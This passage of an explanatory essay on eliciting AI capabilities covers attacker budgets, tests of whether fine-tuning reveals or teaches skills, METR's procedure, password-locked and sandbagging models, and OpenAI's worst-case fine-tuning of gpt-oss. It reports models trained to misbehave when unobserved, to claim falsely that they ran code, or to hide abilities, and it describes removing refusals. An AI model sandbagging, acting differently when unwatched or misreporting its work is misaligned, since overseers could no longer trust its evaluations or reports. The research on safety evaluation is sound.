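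But the expert's fee is a poor guide to what a criminal would pay. Most experts would refuse the job at any price, so a criminal who can't hire one might be willing to spend ten times the fee on a model. METR points out that the comparison will also become less useful as models improve, and it means little for a task no available expert could do.

The remaining option is to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. METR considers a raw score good enough if the tester has already spent a reasonable amount and spending more makes little difference. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on a similar basis. With this approach, testers don't have to guess what an attacker can afford, but the score may keep rising far beyond the budget of any relevant attacker, and finding where it stops may be too expensive. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch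 AI in which models rebuild existing programs. One model used up to 1 billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

A flat curve can also be misleading. A tester who ran The Last Ones with 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen no completed runs and might have concluded that more computation was useless, but the first successes needed at least 30 million. Counting completed steps as well as completed runs would make this mistake less likely, because the number of steps can rise while the success rate is still zero. Even when a curve has really flattened, it has done so only for one scaffold. AISI has warned that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

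It would make sense for the invented company to plot the score against spending and mark each attacker's budget on the curve. If the score is still rising at the novice's $200, a small error in that budget could change the answer. If the company can't afford to test up to the funded group's budget, its last score is only a lower bound on what that group could get from the model.

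## Telling whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it

The invented company got its 93% score by training the model on near-copies of the test tasks. It has a reason to discount this score, because enough training can teach a model almost anything. But fine-tuning is also one of the strongest ways to elicit a latent capability, so a company that ignored every score from a fine-tuned model could miss an ability that someone with the weights could bring out in a few hours.

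Scores alone don't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Suppose two models each solve 4% of the hacking tasks before training and 80% after. Model A could already hack, and training only got it to use that ability (elicitation). Model B learned to hack from the training examples (teaching).

### What the retrained model says about the original

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, since they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. On their view, the fine-tuned model's success doesn't directly show what the original could do. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with making the original, they count the success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest that limited fine-tuning could be a practical alternative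 to searching for the best prompt, and that the computation it takes could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

How strong this evidence is depends on how quickly a model without the ability could learn it. Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has the ability or lacks it. Suppose also that 20 training examples are enough for 80% of the models that have it and 10% of those that lack it. If the model succeeds after 20 examples, the chance that it already had the ability is

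0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

If the task is so easy that half of the models without the ability could learn it from 20 examples, the chance that the model already had the ability is only 62%. A tester therefore needs to know how models without the ability respond to the same training, and needs a way to define "very little" training.

### Training a few parameters

One way to limit training is to let it change only a few of the model's parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, did this by choosing the parameters at random, training only those and leaving the rest alone. It compared the result with the pretrained model and with a version in which training could change everything:

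share of gap recovered = (score with few parameters − score before) / (score with all parameters − score before).

If a model scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a version that scores 50% has recovered half the gap. The paper found that training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and when models used more computation to answer.

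These numbers are tiny for models with billions of parameters. A 32-bit parameter can hold at most 32 bits of information, so 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. The random choice matters because a tester who carefully picked which parameters to train could pass extra information to the model through that choice. 400 bytes seems too little to teach a complicated skill from scratch, so most of what the model needed was probably there already.

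The paper describes its counts as upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, since a better choice of parameters or a better training method might need fewer. The relationship between parameters trained and gap recovered fits a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve, so no point on it marks where elicitation ends and teaching begins.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows why comparison models are useful. It examines behaviours that a model is known to be capable of but rarely shows, so what it measures is closer to propensity than to capability. The researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. One version, for example, left out clear risks. Each version had a control without the hidden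 behaviour, and testing with ten kinds of prompting attack didn't distinguish the versions from their controls.

Kane and colleagues then trained all ten models on 450 open examples of the misbehaviour, changing a random 5% of the trainable parameters. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour adopted the misbehaviour more strongly than its control. Changing too few parameters taught neither model anything, and changing too many let the control catch up.

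They got a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that nobody had deliberately given a hidden behaviour. An earlier search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

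The percentages don't carry over from one case to another. For apparent emotional distress in Google's Gemma 3, Kane and colleagues report that matching full training took 15–25% of the parameters in one comparison and only 5% in another. All five Qwen3-8B versions struggled to learn laziness (doing only part of a list of tasks), even the one with laziness as its hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues suspect the format caused the difficulty, because the other behaviours involved ordinary prose. A tester who relied on a fixed cut-off could have wrongly concluded that this version had no hidden laziness.

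### Counting the information a model absorbs

Another approach is to measure how much a model learns from its training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this called excess description length, or EDL. It is based on the model's loss on each correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and one quarter gives 2 bits.

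Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer the model expects takes few bits to send. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way. By the end, Bob has all the answers and can produce the same trained model as Alice. Some of the bits Alice sent are now part of what the model has learned. To find out how many, we subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

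EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind.

Suppose Models A and B train on eight multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, so their first loss is 2 bits.

| Loss in bits (invented example) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
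|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 11.2 |

Both end with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new questions, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 87%. Model A's EDL is 3.7 − 8 × 0.2 = 2.1 bits, and Model B's is 11.2 − 1.6 = 9.6 bits. They started and finished at the same level, but B had to absorb more than four times as much information to get there. (Real teaching usually takes far more than eight examples.)

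The two models' EDL per example also changes differently with more data. The next table gives the EDL per example if training stops after different numbers of questions, assuming that a model's average loss on new questions equals its loss on the next question in the sequence, and that both models' loss stays at 0.2 bits after the eighth question.

| Training examples | Model A, bits per example | Model B, bits per example |
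|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

Model A gets most of what it needs from the first example, so each further example adds less. Model B has to learn several things before it improves on new questions, so its EDL per example rises before it falls. Donoway and colleagues calculate that, for a task made up of K separate concepts that the model must each see at least once, EDL per example peaks after about 1.8 × K examples, or about 180 examples for 100 concepts.

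They report both patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, as well as the 1-billion-parameter TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that presents this kind of evidence, also covers reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach similar performance, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance.

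One example can greatly improve a model's performance because the example may only need to show what kind of answer the user wants. The answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a model that can already add needs only one sample answer to produce the right kind.

The most convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand. The researchers took a task that a model would normally have to be taught, and first trained it on a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. The task then behaved like elicitation and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is good evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows, because the researchers had put the knowledge there themselves. (*The Elicitation Game* and other studies use planted abilities for a similar reason.)

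The researchers also shuffled the answers in the training data, so that there was no general pattern to learn. EDL fell to almost zero, as the theory predicts. A model that only memorises its training answers therefore scores almost zero, provided that the test questions are new, which they weren't in the invented company's 93% run.

EDL also helps to explain the parameter counts. Training only a limited number of parameters starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once the model has to absorb too much information per parameter. Donoway and colleagues put this limit at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching, but they don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these figures.

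### What the model could already reach

Both of these measures look at what happens during training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead ask what the model could do beforehand. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

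They start from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, gets rewards for good ones and pays a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In this formula, p₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, q(y|x) is the new probability and R(x, y) is the reward. A large β keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the reward.

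Suppose that 0.1% of a model's responses to a hacking task succeed, and that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of each successful response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling, and the success rate rises to about 96%. The model could already have solved the task before training if someone had let it try a few thousand times and checked the answers, though the ability would look new on a chart of scores. If β is 1, the success rate rises only to about 0.27%.

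A response can have a probability above zero and still be out of the model's reach. Language models, like Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM, normally give every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so counting any nonzero probability as enough would credit them with every ability that can be written down as text. The formula could raise UNIFORM's chance of a correct answer from 1 in 10⁴⁷ to one half, with a β of about 0.009, but it assumes that every response has already been given its reward. A real training run can reward a success only after the model has produced one, and UNIFORM would need about 10⁴⁷ attempts to do so.

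Li and Liu therefore distinguish four regimes by how the original model behaves within a realistic budget.

| Regime | The original model | What produces the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already succeeds often | Examples that make success more dependable |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but does so within a large number of attempts | Training that makes rare successes common |
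| Barrier-crossing discovery | Would have to get through a chain of unlikely steps | Search, tools or feedback on the steps |
| Unsupported | Gives the behaviour no probability at all | New information or a different way of learning |

The Last Ones, with its 32 steps, shows what a barrier could look like. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right and must start over after any failure. It would complete the whole attack about once in 4 billion attempts. If a program saved the model's progress after every successful step, the model would need only about 64 tries at single steps on average. Li and Liu would count training on whole attacks found by such a search as barrier-crossing, because ordinary sampling would almost never produce them.

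A capability tester might see this differently, because a scaffold can save progress and using a better scaffold counts as elicitation. The two views are compatible if the tester chooses the scaffold before asking what training added. A model that can't carry out an attack alone may be able to with the scaffold, and in that case training the scaffolded model may only make it succeed more often.

Li and Liu also point out that the name of the training method doesn't settle whether an ability was revealed or taught. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples, can do more than bring out old abilities, as it is often said to do, because the examples can come from a much stronger model and contain things the original could never have produced. Reinforcement learning, often said to discover new abilities, can simply make rare successes common. One objection is that reinforcement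 learning has found strategies that no human demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that it can help to create capabilities, but they credit the search, tools or feedback that expose new behaviour for it to reward.

### Where to draw the line

None of these measures sharply separates abilities that fine-tuning revealed from those it taught. The gap closes gradually as more parameters are changed, a model can know part of what a task requires, and accessible support depends on how many attempts are allowed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* also leaves uncertain cases between tasks that are practically impossible and tasks the model solves reliably.

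The choice of training data affects both the parameter count and EDL. Examples that show exactly what the tester wants will bring out an ability faster than confusing ones, but the match doesn't have to be perfect. Kane and colleagues could separate seven models with hidden behaviours from an ordinary one using examples that were only related to those behaviours. The training method also matters, because if each update to the weights is too small, the losses stay high for longer and an existing ability can look newly taught.

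Fine-tuning results are more informative when few examples were needed than when many were. If a model can do a task after training on 20 examples, then 20 are enough, however unskilled the tester. But if the tester needed 20,000, a more skilled one might have needed only 20. A company could therefore train a model badly and cite the large number of examples as evidence that it had to teach the model the ability.

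EDL can mislead in other ways. Part of what a model learns may be the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL is also an average, so it can hide a rare but important skill. If a trick saves 5 bits on 1% of tasks, it lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits, yet on a dangerous task an attacker might need that trick to succeed.

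An advantage of accessible support is that a tester can examine it before any training, by running the original model many times. But refusals can make the result misleading. If a model refuses a hacking request in all of a million tries, a successful attack will seem to be outside its accessible support, and removing the refusals would count as creating a capability. EDL would probably handle this case better, because the model's loss should fall quickly once training starts. A tester using accessible support should therefore start with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

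### Abilities that are cheap to teach

A model may also need little training because there wasn't much to learn, rather than because it already had the ability. For example, a model might be able to do everything needed to break into a certain company's network except guess an administrator's password. If the password is eight random characters from a set of 64, it contains 48 bits of information. Training the model on the password gives it information it couldn't have had before, and it can then complete the attack.

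A model could often have nearly all the skills for a dangerous task but lack one fact or trick. Supplying it would still be teaching the model the ability, even if that took only a page of text. For anyone worried about an attack, the fact that a page is enough matters more than whether the model had the ability before reading it.

The main argument for ignoring the distinction in risk assessment is that thieves with a model's weights and €1 million don't care whether their training revealed an ability or taught it. The company should estimate what they could achieve with that money, and C_a, the set of set-ups they could choose, already includes any training they can afford. Redwood Research lists fine-tuning on the specific dangerous task as one of two common elicitation methods, alongside prompting a model that has no refusal training. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss also used further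 training.

Many of the people a company worries about can't retrain the model. A novice who can only chat with the model can benefit from a latent ability as soon as someone finds the right jailbreak, but probably can't use one that takes 10,000 training examples to create. (If the only thing missing is a short fact, the novice could paste it into the prompt.) A model acting by itself might also use an ability it already has, even with nobody there to teach it a new one. In these cases, a score from a heavily fine-tuned version could greatly overstate the danger.

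The source of the training data matters too. If a group needs thousands of expert examples to train a model to hack, it must already have access to a lot of expertise, and the model may add less than its score suggests. This argument is weaker if another AI model can write the examples cheaply. Donoway and colleagues add that bringing out a latent capability may take very little data and computation, while teaching a new one takes more, in more predictable amounts. If they are right, the distinction helps a company judge how suddenly its estimate could go out of date.

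The invented company should repeat the training on networks that don't resemble the test, vary the number of examples, and give the same training to an older model that can't hack. It doesn't need to decide whether its 93% was "really" elicitation. Suppose 20 examples raise the new model from 22% to 70%, while the older model needs 10,000 to reach 70%. The company should then assume that a good prompt or scaffold might get a similar result without training, and take the 70% seriously even when assessing the risk from the novice. If the new model also needs 10,000 examples, the 70% is mainly a reason to protect the weights from the funded group.

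## Running the elicitation and checking that it worked

Once the invented company has chosen its attackers, its budgets and the training it will allow, someone still has to run the elicitation and check that it worked. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that a bug in the scaffold cut off half of the model's instructions.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* includes a procedure for telling these apart. METR published the guide in March 2024 as an early "beta" draft, and it is still labelled version 0.1. The guide is meant for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish by themselves, though METR thinks much of it applies to other dangers too. It aims to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without testers having to do all of that improvement first. METR hopes a small, experienced team could do the work within a month.

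### From basic tools to the test set

The testers begin by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They also give it a scaffold. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands and read the results, and keep working on tasks too long to fit in its context window. If it is noticeably worse at these basics than the previous generation of models, the set-up probably needs more work. If the testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

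Next, the testers work on a development set, a group of tasks they keep separate from the test set that will produce the final score. They run the model, look for the most important causes of failure, try to fix them and run it again. They can stop once they have fixed all the easily repaired failures and dealt with every other major type. They can also stop if they have dealt with the five biggest causes and new types keep appearing. They run the model on the test set only after they have finished this work.

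If a tester used the same tasks to choose a prompt and to measure the model's score, luck would inflate the score. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of solving each task with any of the prompts. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 42% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

This is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. The guidance suggests splitting the tasks into three sets, with two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The invented company could split its 200 tasks into sets of 4, 146 and 50. But a score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so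 the company might do better to write more tasks.

### Three kinds of failure

METR sorts failures by how easily testers could fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that would also work on nearly any other set of tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, perhaps because the model isn't good enough or because nobody has built the right tool. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix might cause problems on others.

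| Kind | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix them | Count as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Try to fix at least the five most important types, or decide to treat them as spurious | Count as a failure, unless the testers chose to treat it as spurious |

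Telling the over-careful model to hurry would help with that task, but might make it careless on the next one.

Refusals are spurious under this scheme because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them. Many bad habits are also spurious, such as giving up with most of the token budget left. METR counts a habit as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. The habit should also recur and err in the same direction each time, as when a model always assumes its tasks are easier than they are. If a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the tokens it needs, the failure is real.

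How the testers sort the failures can change the score a great deal. Suppose the invented company's model solves 20 of the 50 test tasks, and the testers judge 9 of its failures spurious, 6 trade-offs and 15 real. Without repairs, the score is 40%. If the testers count the spurious failures as successes, it is 58%, and if they also count the trade-offs, it is 70%. Fixing the spurious failures and rerunning those tasks is more accurate than counting them as successes, because a model given its full instructions may still fail for some other reason. If only 6 of the 9 repaired runs succeed, the score is 52%.

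### The sorting rule as a definition of ideal conditions

METR's rule on which failures testers may repair also defines a set of ideal conditions. Under this rule, a model has a capability if it would succeed once testers had made every repair that is easy and would work almost anywhere. These conditions are more generous than normal ones, which leave refusals in place, but stricter than allowing any change that leads to success, because the real failures remain.

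A fix that helps with nearly every task can't contain the answer to any particular one, so requiring fixes to work almost anywhere also largely enforces the earlier ban on supplying the answer. The requirement also settles the unclear case of the hint about the login page. METR counts a failure as real if the model fails because it lacks a hint that only one task needs, but as spurious if it fails because it lacks a general fact such as today's date, which a tester can put in every prompt.

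The rule's weak point is that testers must judge which fixes are "obvious". Inexperienced testers will see fewer of them, so they'll classify more failures as real and report a lower score. The rule is also the same for every attacker, so it removes every refusal even when the claim is about a novice with a chat window. It also counts a real failure when the model lacks only an administrator's password, even though a well-funded group might buy that password from an employee.

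METR based its three categories of failure on its experience of testing models, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked by experiment that the categories are natural groups. It warned that testers who put failures in the wrong category can underestimate or overestimate the model's capabilities.

Sorting has become more laborious since then, because it depends on people reading what the model did, and the record of a single Zero Energy run is far too long for anyone to read closely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests scanning the records with other language models, after checking their judgements against people's on a sample. Using models this way is probably unavoidable, but a scanner could miss an unfamiliar kind of failure, and the testers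 would then leave it in the score.

### Warning signs and the final report

After the test runs, METR has the testers look for signs that something went wrong. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests they fitted the prompts and tools too closely to the tasks they practised on. Success rates should be near 100% on the easiest tasks and near zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks may point to poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may mean a lucky guess is enough to pass. If scores on repeated runs of one task vary widely, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, the instructions may be ambiguous or the scaffold may sometimes crash.

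METR makes it harder to discount a success than a failure. To exclude a task because the model had memorised the solution, testers need specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published answer, and not just a high score compared with similar tasks. If removing or repeating runs significantly lowers the total score, METR treats this as evidence that the testers were gaming the evaluation. This makes sense when the testers work for the developer, which usually benefits from a low score.

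The testers then write a report that lists any warning signs and explains why the model fell short in each test run that scored below full marks. They formally declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They don't have to rule out that another team could try a hundred strategies and find one that works. Ideally, METR would have a second team try to beat the score, and would later compare the estimate with what the model turned out to do. The second team is the best protection against the problem with "obvious", but only if it is at least as skilled as the first.

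The AI Security Institute's checklist of elicitation practices covers establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures and trying every prompting technique that could help. The institute's researchers also report the methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

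The international network adds that testers should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, explains that a capability claim is only about one testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability. The network also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a badly configured server can make a model perform worse without any visible error. Its guidance doesn't cover models that work through long tasks with tools, so it refers testers to METR's example protocol, among other sources, for those.

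### Planting an ability to see whether testers find it

METR suggests one more check, though it doesn't require it. The testers run the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to do well at a task only when the prompt contains a certain password. The researchers know what the model can do, because they have the password, and the testers don't. If the elicitation works, the lock should make no difference to the final score. Otherwise, the result can be expressed as

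share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 6% when locked, 46% with the password and 38% after elicitation, the testers have recovered 32 of the 40 percentage points that the password unlocks, or 80%.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used this method to find out when fine-tuning works. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the password was present. The tasks included writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

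When the model had to write a long answer, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password. But when the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below what the model achieved with the password, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude.

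They also tried reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can write a good example but someone can recognise a right answer. It recovered most of the performance on programming and explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In Li and Liu's terms, the locked model could barely reach the hidden skill by sampling, although the skill was still in the weights.

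### The Elicitation Game and its follow-ups

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, compared more methods on models that were harder to unlock. Some were ordinary password-locked models, and others were locked with circuit-breaking, which changes both the model's answers and its internal activity when the password is absent.

The paper compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, in which a tester changes the model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it, but many outside evaluators can't because they don't have the weights.

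Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on the same two kinds of model. They also introduced their own method, which adjusts only a few of the model's attention heads (parts that carry information between tokens). They chose the heads whose links with related heads weakened most when the model underperformed. The table gives the accuracy they reached with four Mistral models. "Base" models have had only general training, and "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions.

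| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
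| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best on all four models. A tester who relied on prompting would have done well on the first three, but might have concluded that the fourth had no hidden capability, because its score was close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Fine-tuning all the weights, the usual recommendation, was worse than a simple prompt on both password-locked models, and its results varied widely from run to run.

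The amount of training data may explain part of this. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples in their main comparison of training methods, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The figures are also accuracies, not shares of the hidden ability recovered, so 61% could represent nearly all of that ability or much less.

A capable model might sandbag, or underperform on purpose, to hide what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes a contest to detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which had planted abilities, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team used prompts, records of the models' answers and measurements of their internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly.

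Once the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly. It ran out of time to train on every task, but later analysis showed that one correct example of a task was enough to recover the planted ability in both models. Identifying the models with hidden abilities was harder than recovering those abilities, because the same training sometimes improved ordinary models too. One ordinary model gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. Most got much better at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

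The rise in a score can also overstate how much ability was hidden. One model with a planted hacking ability improved by about 35 points after training on one example, but the password that unlocked the ability raised its score by only 13. Some of the extra gain must have come from something other than unlocking, such as ordinary improvement at the task. A company that saw only the 35-point rise would be right to treat it as a warning, but would wrongly attribute all of it to hidden ability.

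Taylor and colleagues trained the models to stop refusing, which cut refusals to almost zero but didn't recover any of the planted abilities, and performance on most tasks got worse. Training on other subjects also didn't unlock the ability that was hidden only in hacking tasks, although it had worked in most of the cases that Greenblatt and colleagues studied. So testers who remove refusals and get good results on general tasks still need to elicit the dangerous ability directly. Taylor and colleagues tested few models, so we can't tell from their results how often this would happen.

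### Why a planted ability may be too easy to find

A planted ability differs from one that nobody hid on purpose. The researchers have usually just trained the model to do the task well with the password, so the skill may be unusually easy to elicit. The lock is also a simple rule, while a natural failure to show an ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one such difference with very small models. Those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards, although all of them eventually unlocked.

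Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that hidden knowledge is so easy to extract from earlier models of this kind that success with them is weak evidence of how well a method would work on more capable ones. Failure is more informative, because if a team can't recover an ability that its own colleagues planted, there is little reason to trust a low score it reports for a new model.

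Even a team that recovers 80% of a planted ability can't use that result to correct its score on the new model. If the new model scores 40%, the team can't divide by 0.8 and report 50%, because it may have missed a different share of the new model's ability. Researchers can also use the password to see what full recovery looks like, but in a real evaluation nobody knows the model's full ability, so testers can't tell whether to stop. The exercise doesn't test whether they can build a good scaffold either, because the right prompt would bring out the hidden ability.

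The invented company could still run the exercise with few resources. One group could plant a hacking ability in an older model and give the elicitation team that model and several unaltered ones for comparison, without revealing which model was altered. The team should have the same amount of time, computation and training examples that it will have for the new model.

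## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI researchers trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They tested these versions and kept them private. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

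### Why released weights need wider conditions

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) points out that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access once it releases the weights. Testing under ideal conditions therefore has to include fine-tuning. For a hosted model, fine-tuning would matter mainly if someone stole the weights.

Tests of an open-weight model have to include retraining even when the threat actor is a novice. A novice can't retrain a large model, but a skilled group can do it once and post the result online. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Even so, developers had often estimated the possible harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

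### The adversary and the training

OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars. This adversary can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can give gpt-oss a lot of further training. OpenAI's researchers played this role, with the same training system the company uses for its reasoning models.

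OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Next, OpenAI made one version for biology and another for hacking. It trained the biology version on specialist material and taught it to search the web while it worked. It trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a security flaw. The hacking version had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, with sites containing the solutions blocked.

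The researchers didn't make a version for AI self-improvement, the other danger that OpenAI's framework tracks. They thought gpt-oss was too far from the High threshold in that area for extra training to make much difference.

### One threshold and one comparison

OpenAI wanted to know whether an adversary could train gpt-oss to the High level in biology or hacking. It also asked whether the release would let people do significantly more in biology than they already could with other open-weight models.

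To answer the question about the threshold, a tester needs an absolute best case, because any extra elicitation might take the model over the line. A comparison is less demanding. Suppose that each model's best possible score is its measured score, s, plus a gap, g, that the testers failed to elicit. Then

difference between best cases = (s₁ − s₂) + (g₁ − g₂).

If the testers underestimate both models' capabilities by the same amount, the difference between the scores is still correct.

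The gap between a model's measured score and its best case probably varied across the models in OpenAI's test. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but tested its open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without any. Suppose gpt-oss scored 50 with a best case of 55, and a rival scored 47 with a best case of 59. Then gpt-oss would seem to lead by 3 points, although the rival's best case was 4 points higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals. This error makes it safer to conclude that gpt-oss added little, because it exaggerates any lead gpt-oss had.

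The comparison also suits a release decision, because an attacker who already has DeepSeek R1 gains only the capability that gpt-oss adds. OpenAI gave this added capability more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after releasing gpt-oss.

OpenAI's main reference for the threshold was o3, one of its hosted models, which it had judged to be below High. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 can still understate what gpt-oss can do at its best, because if the researchers failed to bring out some ability in gpt-oss, its score is too low, however well they measured o3.

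### The biology results

The model scores below come from Papernotes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and the expert scores come from OpenAI. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Released gpt-oss | Refusals removed | Full biology training | Best open-weight rival | o3 | Experts |
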